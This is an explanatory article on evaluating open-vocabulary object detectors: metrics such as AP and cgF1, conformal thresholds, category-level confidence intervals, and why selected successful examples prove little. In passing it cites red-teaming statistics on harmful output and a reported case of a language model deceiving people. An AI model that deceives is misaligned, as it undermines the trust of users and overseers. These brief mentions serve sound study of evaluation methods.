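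The correction makes little difference for ordinary categories but a large difference for detailed descriptions. Grounding DINO's score fell from 55.3 to 52.5 on COCO, but from 35.3 to 10.7 on descriptions of how people interact with objects. On those descriptions, its lead over the detector Detic shrank from 28.1 points to 4.6.

NMS-AP is suitable only for category names that exclude each other. If a system labels the same object "canoe" and "boat", NMS-AP would delete one of the two correct answers. It can also remove a correct box when two different objects overlap closely, such as a vase and the flowers in it.

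Carion and colleagues use a metric called cgF1, which scores only what a user would see at a fixed threshold, normally 0.5. It has two parts. The localisation part uses only pairs in which the named thing is present. It counts correct boxes (TP), wrong boxes (FP) and missed objects (FN) over all of these pairs, and computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The full metric averages F1 over ten IoU cut-offs, but the boxes here fit their objects perfectly, so every cut-off gives the same value. The detector reports three correct boxes and two wrong ones and misses the wooden ladle in picture 3, so F1 is 6/9 = 0.67.

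The other part is the presence correlation from the earlier results on SAM 3. It uses all eight pairs of query and picture, and ignores where the boxes are:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The letters now count pairs instead of boxes, and TN is the number of absent queries for which the detector correctly returned nothing. The example has three correct "yes" answers, one wrong "no", two wrong "yes" answers and two correct "no" answers, so the correlation is 4/√240 = 0.26. The final score is

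cgF1 = 100 × F1 × MCC = 100 × 0.67 × 0.26 = 17.2

Two variations help show what each metric measures. In one, all ten scores are halved. In the other, the detector recognises wood, so the two scores for each wooden ladle swap.

| Detector | AP | NMS-AP | F1 | Presence correlation | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7 | 41.7 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 17.2 |
| All scores halved | 66.7 | 41.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
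| Recognises wood | 91.7 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 62.0 |

The detector that recognises wood has a perfect NMS-AP, yet a user who asked for a wooden ladle would still see boxes around steel ones. NMS-AP removes those boxes using the correct labels, which a user doesn't have. It is therefore a good way to test whether the right name scores highest, but it poorly reflects what users will see.

### Good rankings with unusable scores

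Halving the scores leaves AP unchanged, as in the earlier umbrella example. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) points out that a detector could score every "banana" box above 0.5 and every "person" box below 0.5 without losing any AP. No single threshold would then work for both names.

The ranking of two detectors tested by Carion and colleagues reverses between benchmarks. The last two rows of the table show their results for outlines, and the other rows show results for boxes.

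| Measure | LLMDet-L | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| AP on LVIS | 42.0 | 35.2 |
| cgF1 on LVIS | 39.3 | 19.9 |
| cgF1 on SA-Co Gold | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| F1 on SA-Co Gold, × 100 | 27.3 | 36.8 |
| Presence correlation on SA-Co Gold | 0.21 | 0.46 |

LLMDet-L's yes-or-no answers on SA-Co Gold are very unreliable, which its AP on LVIS does not show. The change of metric does not explain the reversal, because LLMDet-L also wins on LVIS under cgF1. The difference must come largely from the test set. SA-Co Gold has many more detailed phrases and near misses than LVIS, and in tests by Ruis and colleagues, LLMDet returned many false boxes for queries naming things that were not in the image.

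The thresholds may also have contributed to the loss, because a threshold that suits LVIS names may be wrong for SA-Co phrases. Carion and colleagues chose the thresholds by cgF1 on LVIS (0.4 for LLMDet-L and 0.2 for OWLv2) and reused them on SA-Co. Testing each detector at several thresholds on SA-Co would show how much of the loss a better threshold could recover.

cgF1 also depends on how often the test asks for absent things. The detector in the earlier example, which responds to 90% of present queries and 5% of absent ones, has a presence correlation of 0.85 if half the queries are for present things, 0.80 at SA-Co Gold's share of 16%, and 0.36 at 1%. Scores from tests with different shares of absent queries are therefore not comparable. If the tester publishes F1 with the detection and false alarm rates, readers can recalculate cgF1 for their own use.

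AP can be adapted to compare scores across names. Dave and colleagues put the boxes for all categories into one ranking and computed a single AP, so a confident error on one name could outrank a correct box for another. They then used the training labels to adjust each category's scores separately. This raised the pooled AP from 27.8 to as much as 29.5, but lowered it for rare categories from 16.1 to about 13. When they used the test labels instead, the score for rare categories rose to between 22 and 25. Much better scores were possible, but there were too few training examples to find the right adjustment.

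*TAG* (2026) reports a related result for SAM 3 on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. Learning a scale and an offset for each category's presence score improved the results, and changing how the text guides the segmentation improved them further. Correcting the scores therefore fixes only part of the problem, and a separate correction for each category cannot be learned until users have chosen their categories.

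### Thresholds for names that nobody has chosen yet

Conformal risk control sets a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a chosen limit. In *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026) studied it for systems that name every pixel in a picture. These systems can return several names for a pixel, such as "table" and "desk". The error is the share of a picture's pixels whose correct name is missing from the answer.

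To keep this error below a limit α, the tester runs the system on n labelled pictures and picks the highest threshold for which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ is the error on picture i. The extra 1 stands for a new picture on which everything goes wrong. With 99 pictures and a limit of 10%, the errors may add up to at most 9, an average of 9.1%. The limit then holds on average for new pictures of the same kind, as long as the scores do not change for other reasons.

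Adding names to the list can change how a model labels pixels that belong to the original names. Munim and colleagues tested this with five released models on three datasets, measuring errors only on those pixels. On ADE20K, they set a 10% error limit with 150 names and then expanded the list to 845. For four of the five models, the error rose above the limit on all three datasets, to between 12.8% and 17.1%. It exceeded the limit in all 500 random divisions of the images. The fifth model, SED, instead began returning more names than necessary, with 8.8 per pixel on ADE20K when 5.3 would have been enough.

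The scores changed for three reasons:

- CAT-Seg, which accounts for three of the models, keeps only the 256 names with the highest initial scores in each part of the picture. Without this step, the error of the smallest CAT-Seg model fell from 15.9% to 7.7%.
- CAT-Seg and SED mix information between the names before scoring them.
- FC-CLIP uses softmax, so each name's score depends on the rest of the list, as in the earlier example with the vase and the bowl.

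Users get little warning from the output when the error rises. On ADE20K, one CAT-Seg model's error rose to 15.2%, but its answers grew only from 1.9 to 2.2 names per pixel. It would have needed 3.5 names per pixel to stay within the limit.

Setting the threshold again with the full list works if everyone uses that list, but not if people choose their own. Munim and colleagues set SED's threshold with all 845 names and then varied the list from picture to picture. With the worst list for each picture, SED's error reached 18.8%.

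Their remedy is to score each name against a fixed reference bank of about 700 names instead of against the other names in the query. Adding "teapot" to the query then cannot change the score for "ladle". All five models stayed within the limit for every list tested, without retraining. CAT-Seg and SED gave at most one extra name per pixel, compared with setting the threshold again for the longer list. The larger CAT-Seg model also took about four times as long to run.

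This guarantee covers only the names used to set the threshold. In an experiment with randomly chosen original names, the threshold kept misses on those names within the limit but missed 23.7% of an added name's pixels. To protect added names, Munim and colleagues applied the same formula to names instead of pictures, so that Lᵢ became the miss rate for name i. Misses on added names fell to 9.1%, but the answers grew from 6.8 to 28.9 names per pixel.

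That approach needs a random sample of the names that people might use. When the original names were the datasets' own frequent categories, the miss rate for added names was between 17.6% and 22.3%. Tests of novel categories are usually set up this way, with common categories as the base. A threshold set on base categories will therefore probably miss too many novel objects, even if the scores don't depend on the list. On ADE20K, labelling 100 randomly chosen added names reduced the miss rate to 9.3%.

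The evidence is more mixed for detectors that draw boxes. Three versions of Grounding DINO stayed within the limit when the list grew from 80 names to 1,204, even without the reference bank. The bank made them about six times faster but reduced their accuracy in naming added objects from 24–34% to 15–17%. OWLv2 does not need a bank because it already scores each name separately.

A tester can use the formula with the miss rates for a random sample of novel names. With 50 names and a limit of 10%, the miss rates can add up to at most 0.1 × 51 − 1 = 4.1, an average of 8.2%. Each name needs its own sample of pictures, chosen in the same way. The resulting threshold limits misses but not false alarms, which the tester must measure with absent queries. If the threshold that prevents enough misses lets through too many false alarms, the detector isn't good enough for the task at any threshold.

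### Averages and intervals over categories

If a detector finds 90 of 100 cups and 2 of 10 ladles, its recall is 84% when the tester pools the objects and 55% when the tester averages the two categories. The pooled figure reflects how well the detector works for a user who mostly looks for cups. A test of new names should normally give each name equal weight, because the aim is to predict how well the detector will work when someone types another new name. AP already averages over categories, but the F1 in cgF1 pools all objects, so a few crowded pictures can dominate it. Carion and colleagues also define a version that gives each pair of phrase and picture equal weight.

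Scores on rare categories are sensitive to a limit in the standard AP program, which for LVIS accepts at most 300 boxes per picture, although there are 1,203 category names. When Dave and colleagues raised the limit to 10,000, an ordinary detector's AP rose from 12.6 to 19.8 on rare categories and from 28.6 to 30.1 on frequent ones. The gap between the groups shrank from 16.0 points to 10.3, with no change to the detector. Dave and colleagues recommend allowing 10,000 boxes per category over the whole test set instead, and Carion and colleagues use this version for LVIS. Scores from the two versions should not be ranked together.

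AP also tends to be too high on small test sets. If a detector ranks equal numbers of correct and wrong boxes at random, its expected AP approaches 0.50 as the test set grows. With one box of each kind, the correct box comes first half the time, so the expected AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. With two of each, averaging over the six possible orders gives 0.68.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same tendency in real data. One detector averaged 24.8 AP on random sets of 5,000 pictures and scored 18.4 on the full set of 20,000. Part of the drop came from the larger share of rare categories in the full set, but AP also fell within the rare, common and frequent groups. To compare base and novel categories fairly, a tester should use the same number of pictures with the object, and the same number without it, for every category.

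A confidence interval around the average should also treat categories, rather than individual objects, as the independent units. Suppose a detector finds 60% of 1,000 objects, 20 from each of 50 categories. If the results for each object were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 3 points either side. But a detector tends to find or miss objects in the same category together. If recall varies between categories with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is 25/√50 = 3.5 points, and the interval extends about 7 points either side.

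A comparison between two detectors can be more precise than either detector's own mean, because both are tested on the same categories. The tester subtracts one detector's AP from the other's for each category and calculates the confidence interval from these differences. If AP varies between 50 categories with a standard deviation of 20 points, each detector's mean has a margin of error of almost 6 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of only 8 points, the margin of error for the difference between the means is about 2.3 points.

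Even so, a small lead is weak evidence that one detector is better. Gupta and colleagues compared two detectors that scored 20.0 and 20.5 on the LVIS test set, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 1.015. With only 50 categories and the same variation, the interval would have been at least four times as wide and would have included zero.

The tester can use the bootstrap for metrics that have no simple formula for the standard error. If the test has 50 categories, a program draws 50 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this several thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. For cgF1, it should draw each phrase together with all its pictures, and draw closely related phrases, such as "steel ladle" and "wooden ladle", as one group. For the drop from base to novel categories, it should draw the base and novel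 categories separately.

The interval around the average applies only to categories like those in the test. Results for 50 kitchen tools can support a prediction about another kitchen tool, but not about surgical instruments, even if the interval is narrow.

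## What a set of successful examples can establish

Researchers who present a new detector usually include some pictures with its boxes drawn on them. These pictures are called qualitative examples when they are used as evidence without a count of the detector's failures. Readers can calculate confidence intervals for them too, but only if they know how the researchers chose the pictures.

### Four claims that one figure can illustrate

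Suppose a figure has eight panels, and in each one the detector has drawn a tight box around a ladle for the query "ladle", a novel category. People could use this figure to support four different claims:

- **Possibility:** the detector can find a ladle at least once.
- **Frequency:** it finds the ladle in most pictures that contain one.
- **Breadth:** it does as well on most other novel categories.
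- **Explanation:** it succeeds because it recognises ladles from the word.

One successful example is usually enough to show that a system can detect a new category that a user names. Whether a set of examples also shows how often the system succeeds depends on how the researchers chose them, and whether it shows that the system works for a wide range of categories depends on how many they tried. To support an explanation of why the system succeeds, the researchers also have to show that a simpler rule would not have produced the same bounding boxes.

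In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, an image and an instruction for each of 62 visual tasks, ran each task 12 times and reported the share of successes. They took any share above zero as a sign of ability and a share near 1 as a sign of reliability. Soon afterwards, in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found promising behaviour in such models but called them "not yet reliable". The two conclusions are compatible because a model can be able to do a task but rarely succeed at it.

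### How selection fills a figure

Suppose a detector finds the ladle in only 5% of the pictures that contain one. A researcher runs it on 200 such pictures and prints eight successes. The chance of having at least eight to print is

1 − Σₖ C(200, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.79

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 7 and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from 200. The detector succeeds ten times on average, so a full figure is the likely result. If the researcher had instead drawn eight pictures at random, the chance of eight successes would have been 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

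| True success rate | Chance of at least eight successes in 200 tries | Chance that eight random tries all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | below one in a million |
| 2% | 0.05 | below one in a million |
| 5% | 0.79 | below one in a million |
| 10% | above 0.999 | below one in a million |
| 50% | above 0.999 | 0.004 |
| 90% | above 0.999 | 0.43 |
| 99% | above 0.999 | 0.92 |

The weight of a result as evidence between two hypotheses is the ratio of its probabilities under each, so a result that is equally likely under both is no evidence. A figure of selected successes therefore can't distinguish a detector that works 10% of the time from one that works 99%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system produce harmful output.

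Suppose a reader initially thinks success rates of 5% and 90% are equally likely. The selected figure multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 1 / 0.79 = 1.27, which raises the probability of the 90% rate from 50% to 56%. Eight successes in eight random draws would multiply those odds by about 11 billion.

If a figure shows eight successful detections and the researcher discloses that they came from 200 tries, the reader can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is above about 2%, because a detector with a 2% rate would succeed eight or more times in 200 tries only 5% of the time. If the number of tries is unknown, the reader can conclude only that the rate is above zero.

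Adding panels to a figure does not strengthen the evidence if the researcher also makes more tries. A detector with a 5% success rate has a probability of about 0.98 of producing enough successes in 2,000 tries to fill an 80-panel figure. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, call this danger a "big data paradox", in which a larger sample makes people more confident even though it is not random.

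A researcher can easily reach 200 tries without noticing, by changing the photograph, the wording of the query, the other names in the list and the score threshold. If four wordings each work on 5% of pictures, independently of one another, at least one works on 18.5%. The researcher then needs 43 pictures on average to fill eight panels, instead of 160. Real wordings tend to work on the same pictures, so the reduction would be smaller. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers can make such choices after seeing the results without realising they are doing anything improper.

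*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the paper on Google's text-to-image model Parti, is unusually open about this process. It states that its most impressive pictures are cherry-picked, and describes an earlier stage that it calls "growing the cherry tree", in which someone tries a prompt, looks at the pictures, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Both the prompt and the picture are therefore selected. To show the range, the paper includes the best and the worst of the eight top-ranked pictures for each step in developing a prompt about a sloth and a van.

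It also reports that, for the prompt "ten red apples", the eight top-ranked pictures in one batch contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. Someone who saw only the second picture might wrongly conclude that Parti can reliably draw ten apples.

Selection can also be part of a published score. Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to colour in every object in 50 easy photographs. Its outlines reached an average IoU of 0.74, using the best frame from the best of ten videos. The researchers note that nobody knows in advance which frame will be best, so they also report results for the last frame. A later paper, *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026), labels scores for the best of several attempts as an upper bound. Picking the best attempt requires knowing the correct answer, which someone searching for a ladle doesn't know.

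### What a few random draws can show

Even a figure with only a few pictures is useful evidence of how often a detector succeeds if the researchers choose the pictures at random before running it. If the true success rate is p, the chance of eight successes in eight draws is p⁸. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.69, so eight successes show with 95% confidence that the rate is above about 69%.

The same reasoning limits the failure rate f after n draws without a failure:

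(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication. The rule is a good approximation when there are more than about 30 draws.

| Random draws, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
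| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when every try succeeds. It calculates the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tries, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests even when some tries fail. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

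The range of success rates consistent with a small set of examples can be estimated with the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, or with a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. For eight successes in eight tries, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 68% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 66% to 99.7%. The difference between them is much smaller than the effect of selecting the pictures.

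A figure that includes a failure can be better evidence of a high success rate than one that shows only successes, if it includes more examples. With 29 successes in 30 random draws, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is above about 85%, compared with 69% for eight successes in eight draws.

These limits apply only to the collection the pictures came from. If the researchers draw from tidy product photographs, the result is weak evidence of how often the detector would find a ladle in a crowded kitchen drawer. Similarly, if Veo 3 succeeded on all 12 tries at a task, the lower limit on its success rate would be about 78%, but only for that image and instruction, because the tries differ only in the random numbers used to generate the video.

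### Eight pictures of one category

Success on eight random pictures of ladles is little evidence that a detector can find whisks or tongs. The detector might do well on ladles because their shape is distinctive, or because many training captions mentioned them. The eight pictures count as one example when judging how many categories it can detect.

Suppose researchers picked "ladle" at random from a list of novel categories, and eight pictures of ladles convinced them that the detector handles that category well. That is one success in one draw, so at 95% confidence the share of categories that the detector handles well could be as low as 5%. If they had instead drawn eight categories at random, with one random picture of each, eight successes would put the average success rate across the whole list above about 69% at the same confidence level. Of these two sets of eight pictures, only the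 second is good evidence that the detector works across many categories.

The same mistake is easy to make with larger samples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges calculating an interval from 370 programming tasks as if they were independent, although they came from only 46 code repositories. This made the interval too optimistic.

Researchers also have to say which categories they mean. Hullman and colleagues criticise studies that leave the target population unstated, because nobody can tell what the results apply to. "Novel categories" could mean the 17 in OV-COCO or every noun that a user might type. Researchers can draw a random sample only from a definite list.

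The word "generalises" causes similar confusion. Lipton and Steinhardt point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that it technically means doing well on test data like the training data, but people also use it for success in a new population or in the real world. A detector that finds cups in unseen photographs generalises in the technical sense, but that doesn't show that it will find ladles. Readers who confuse the two senses will overestimate what the detector can do.

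### When one failure outweighs many successes

No number of successes can prove a universal claim, such as "this detector finds any object you name". One failure refutes such a claim, provided that the object is visible, the query fits the object, and the detector ran with reasonable settings. One genuine success is enough to prove a claim that something is possible, which no number of failures can disprove.

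Most useful claims are about rates, and a single failure rarely refutes them. A detector that succeeds 90% of the time has a 57% chance of failing at least once on eight randomly chosen examples.

A failure can count in a system's favour. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful output, 1% and 0.5%, in a test of 520 prompts. A tester would expect about five harmful outputs at 1%, so exactly one is about seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, and none is about 14 times as likely. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful output instead favours the higher rate, by a factor of 1.5. The same calculation works for a detector's false alarms, so whether one false alarm counts against the detector depends on how many the tester expected.

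People also select failures. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of an early language model, includes the remark that "critics like to share bad samples even more" than others like to share good ones. The Parti paper says that its examples of errors were selected, that many ranked low among the model's outputs, and that the model often produced a good picture for the same prompt. Selected failures are therefore no better than selected successes as a guide to how often a model fails.

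One remedy is to publish every result. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested GPT-3 on a set of questions and said he had published every example he ran with the prompt he used. Readers can therefore count the errors. But Davis chose the questions himself, so the count doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 would fail on other people's questions.

A system may also fail because of how it was asked. When Hochlehnert and colleagues described a colour change to a video model in words, the model did no better than if it had left the image unchanged. When they added one example image, its error fell in 31 of the 32 prompt formats. So a failed query is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, although the failure still matters to a user who can only type words.

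### Whether the detector used the word

Even on a randomly chosen picture, a detector may draw a correct box while making little use of the query. Kaur's rule also applies here. If a detector that recognises ladles always finds them, one success multiplies the odds that the tested detector recognises ladles by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that a detector ignoring the word would have boxed the ladle anyway.

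The detector that always boxes the largest object found 80% of the ladles, so ε is 0.8 and one success multiplies the odds by only 1.25. Eight successes on randomly chosen pictures multiply them by 1 / 0.8⁸, or about 6. If every picture instead contained five equally prominent objects and the rival detector picked one at random, eight successes would multiply the odds by 5⁸, or about 390,000. The choice of pictures therefore matters more for this claim than the number of pictures.

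These crowded pictures would rule out prominence as an explanation, but others would remain. For example, the detector might select whatever lies next to a saucepan.

Research on animals shows how long such explanations can go unnoticed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and this became a famous piece of evidence. But researchers recorded the most impressive signs without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. A researcher who puts the ladle in the middle of an empty table helps the detector in a similar way.

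Saying that a detector "understands" ladles makes such problems harder to see. Lipton and Steinhardt object to technical terms that suggest a human ability without evidence for it, such as "reading comprehension". A study they cite found that 73% of the questions in a well-known reading comprehension test could be answered from a single sentence of the passage. Lipton and Steinhardt ask researchers to separate speculation from explanation and to rule out rival hypotheses.

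The claim that a detector "understands" a word needs to be restated as predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If the detector recognises ladles from the word "ladle", it should return no box when the image has no ladle, and its box should move when the query changes from "steel ladle" to "wooden ladle" in an image that has both.

Rerunning the detector on the same eight pictures would produce the same eight boxes, so it would not settle the question. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, note that results can be reproducible and technically correct but presented in a misleading way. They add that the main conferences have no official route for publishing a critique, so a misleading account may go uncorrected for years.

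### What examples do better than averages

Examples are good evidence that something is possible. If people believe that no detector can find a transparent bowl from the phrase "see-through object", one genuine success proves them wrong. Some researchers use examples only for this purpose. Summerfield and colleagues quote researchers who reported a single case of deception by a language model, called it an "existence proof", and drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour occurs.

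Examples also reveal different kinds of error, which a single average quality score would not separate. The Parti paper sorts its chosen failures into types. In one, a colour spreads from one object to another, so that baseballs next to tennis balls turn yellow. In another, the model draws something the prompt says is absent, such as bananas on a plate that should have none.

A detector may label a vase as a bowl or detect an umbrella with too little confidence. Both errors can lower its average score, but adding a category name to the query may fix the first, and lowering the confidence threshold may fix the second. Examining individual errors can help distinguish such problems, and Lipton and Steinhardt list this kind of qualitative error analysis among the ways to understand a method.

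Individual failures can also suggest what to measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) discusses a customer who bought a full-fare ticket after Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong advice. From this case, the paper derives measurements of whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy and whether the system can tell when to decline to answer.

Looking at pictures can expose bad labels, too. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on a test of finding edges in photographs, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. Wiedemer and colleagues found that many of its drawings were more detailed than the human labels. Veo 3 lost points for correctly outlining leaves and tyre profiles that the annotators had left out, though the pictures don't show how much of the gap these omissions explain.

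The measure can also be misleading. On one set of detailed descriptions, Parti had a worse image-quality score than XMC-GAN, an older model trained on that dataset (15.97 against 14.12, where lower is better). Yet Parti's developers judged its pictures to be much better, and they warn against relying on that score alone. Developers may favour their own system, but human raters in a blind comparison on COCO captions also preferred Parti's pictures for realism, in 91.7% of cases.

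To learn which errors are common, and not just which ones exist, a tester needs a random sample of failures. By the same 3/n rule, a type of error that doesn't appear in 30 randomly chosen failures probably accounts for less than about 10% of all failures.

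## Checking an example and publishing examples that count as evidence

A photograph shows a slotted spoon beside a saucepan on a cooker. The query is "slotted spoon", a novel category, and the detector draws a tight box around the spoon with a score of 0.62. The detector may have recognised the spoon from its name, but the box has at least six other possible explanations. A researcher can test most of them by changing one thing and running the detector again.

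| Other explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data included slotted spoons | Search the data for the name, its synonyms and similar pictures | Many matches |
| The spoon was the only prominent object | Ask for a corkscrew, which is not in the picture | A box around the spoon with a similar score |
| The cooker and saucepan gave it away | Paint out the spoon, or move it to a garden bench | A box where the spoon used to be, or no box on the bench |
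| The detector used "spoon" and ignored "slotted" | Ask for a wooden spoon | The same box with a similar score |
| The list of names left no better choice | Add "ladle", "spatula" and "spoon" to the list | The spoon gets one of the new names |
| The viewpoint or threshold was favourable | Photograph the spoon from other angles and try other thresholds | The box appears only in a few cases |

Only the exposure search gives evidence about whether the category was new. A detector trained on thousands of slotted spoons annotated with boxes should easily pass the other five checks. Passing them is evidence that the predicted box depends on the word and the object, which any claim about generalisation also requires.

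### Changing the picture and the words

The researcher should compare scores as well as boxes. If "corkscrew" puts a box on the spoon with a score of 0.58, the name "slotted spoon" added only 0.04. If the score is 0.12, the name made a large difference, even though both queries put the box on the spoon. Asking for the saucepan is also useful, because the box should then move.

Two edits help test whether the detector relies on the setting. If the researcher paints out the spoon and a box remains, the cooker and saucepan were enough to produce it. Grounding DINO made this kind of error in *MissingBench-Verified*, reporting removed handlebars and spouts almost as often as those still present. If the researcher pastes the spoon onto a garden bench and the box disappears, the detector probably needed the kitchen. Editing itself can disturb a detector, so a good control is to paint out an empty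 patch of worktop and confirm that the box around the spoon stays.

Some detectors are designed to use an object's surroundings. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built one, described in *Unveiling the Unknown*, that learns from relations between neighbouring objects. In one of the paper's examples, this made the detector more confident about a skateboard with a person on it. That is useful for finding skateboards in use, but it may not help someone find one leaning against a garage wall.

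Names that contain a familiar noun need a different check. Gu and colleagues, who built ViLD, treat "toy" as a base category and "toy elephant" as a novel one. A detector that ignores "elephant" will still box a toy elephant correctly if the picture contains no other toys. The researcher can reveal this by adding a toy truck to the picture and asking for the toy elephant and the toy truck in turn. A detector that ignores "toy" would pass that test, so another picture should show the toy elephant beside a stone elephant.

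A detector may also pick the right name because the list contains nothing better. *CLIP*, the blog post in which OpenAI introduced the model, reports that when the list included offensive categories such as "criminal" and "animal", CLIP put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 20 or under into those categories. Adding the missing name "child" reduced this to about 8.7%.

Shorter lists can also lower scores, as they did for Grounding DINO-L. Carion and colleagues tested GLEE, an open-vocabulary system for images and videos, with all of a dataset's names at once and with one name at a time. On a video dataset with about 1,200 names, its mAP was 20.8 with the full list and 9.3 with single names. On the SA-Co videos, GLEE tracked objects slightly better with single names, but it did poorly both ways. Researchers can't assume that a longer list makes the task harder, and should try both shorter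 and longer ones.

### How the view and the threshold change the result

A favourable camera position can make a difficult search look easy. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) measured this in simulated scenes where a robot has to find a target food item, such as a can of soup. Other food items stand between the target and a fixed camera. The simulator records which pixels belong to the target, so the study could measure its visibility without a detector. The target counts as visible if at least 40 of its pixels appear in the image.

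| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target visible from the fixed camera | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Target visible from the best of 24 positions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding DINO reports the target from the fixed camera | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

A researcher who chose the best camera position for each scene could fill a figure with clear views of the target, but a robot with a fixed camera would rarely have such a view in the most crowded scenes.

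The detections from the fixed camera can look convincing as well. With 12 items in front of the target, Grounding DINO still reported it in 92% of scenes, but all of its confident boxes were on similar items. OWLv2 and SAM 3 put all their confident detections on the target when there were three items in front of it, and none when there were 12.

If a picture is supposed to show that the detector found one particular, half-hidden can, a box on another can is an error, even though it is a correct answer to the query "can". Readers can't tell from the detector's box alone whether it found the intended can, so the researcher should also mark that can by hand.

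In a separate test, five items of similar size hid a soup can from the fixed camera in each of 40 scenes. One method used only the fixed view. The other searched several camera positions, chose the three views with the highest presence scores, and combined them to estimate the can's position.

| Result | Fixed view | Three selected views combined |
|---|---|---|
| Target can be located | 5% | 100% |
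| Estimate within 10 cm | 2% | 58% |
| Estimate within 8 cm | 0% | 22% |

The test changed two things at once, since the better method had better views and more of them. Running that method with only its best view would show how much of the gain came from combining views. The result also depends on the cut-off for success. The median error was 9.8 cm, and tightening the cut-off from 10 to 8 cm removes more than half of the successes.

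The selection here was fair because a robot can calculate presence scores itself and use them to move its camera. If a researcher looks at 24 photographs and picks the one in which the detector did best, the researcher is using knowledge that a user would not have. Researchers should therefore state in the caption who or what chose the view.

Crowding can reduce detection even when nothing hides the target. When He arranged the items in a ring that left the target in view, the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO reported the target fell from 100% to about 40% as the number of items grew to 12. Detecting one can on an empty table is therefore weak evidence that a system can detect it on a full shelf.

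The threshold can have an equally large effect. At thresholds from 0.25 to 0.35, Grounding DINO reported the target in at least 95% of the scenes where nothing hid it, but at two higher thresholds it did so in 47% and 16% of them. A low threshold also has a drawback. To report the target in 95% of the scenes where it was visible, OWLv2 needed a threshold of 0.003, and at that threshold it also reported the target in 95% of the most crowded scenes. If a figure is given without its threshold, readers can't tell whether the threshold was very high or very low.

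Grounding DINO had similar trouble in real videos. In 138 frames, an object's visible area had shrunk to less than 30% of its usual size. The detector reported the object in 99% of these frames, but 94% of those boxes missed it. The IoU rule may explain some of the misses, because a box around the whole object would not match the small part still in view. But in the three clips that also showed another object of the same category, the detector boxed the right one in none of the 39 frames.

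### What three published figures show

Gu and colleagues included pictures of what they call interactive detection. ViLD first finds objects using its usual list, then chooses between more specific names that the user types, such as "husky" and "shiba inu". Gu and colleagues do not say how they chose the pictures. The pictures show that ViLD can sometimes tell two breeds apart after it has found the dogs, a narrower ability than finding every husky in a photograph.

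The short list makes success easier. Because ViLD uses softmax, one of the two names must score at least 0.5, even if the dog is a poodle. A random choice between two breeds is right half the time, so one correct answer can at most double the odds that ViLD recognises the breed. With 20 equally plausible breeds on the list, one correct answer could multiply those odds by 20. Adding "poodle" and "wolf" to the list would be a simple check.

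The paper's tables instead measure how well ViLD detects objects when it has to choose among all 1,203 LVIS names. The pictures also come from a larger version of ViLD, which scored 18.7 AP on novel categories, compared with 16.1 for the version used for the main results. Gu and colleagues printed some failures too.

Carion and colleagues showed outlines from SAM 3 and OWLv2 side by side and described the pictures as examples of SAM 3 "improving segmentation". The caption suggests that they chose cases in which SAM 3 did better, and it gives no rule for selecting them. The figure therefore shows that SAM 3 can succeed where OWLv2 fails, but not how often the reverse happens.

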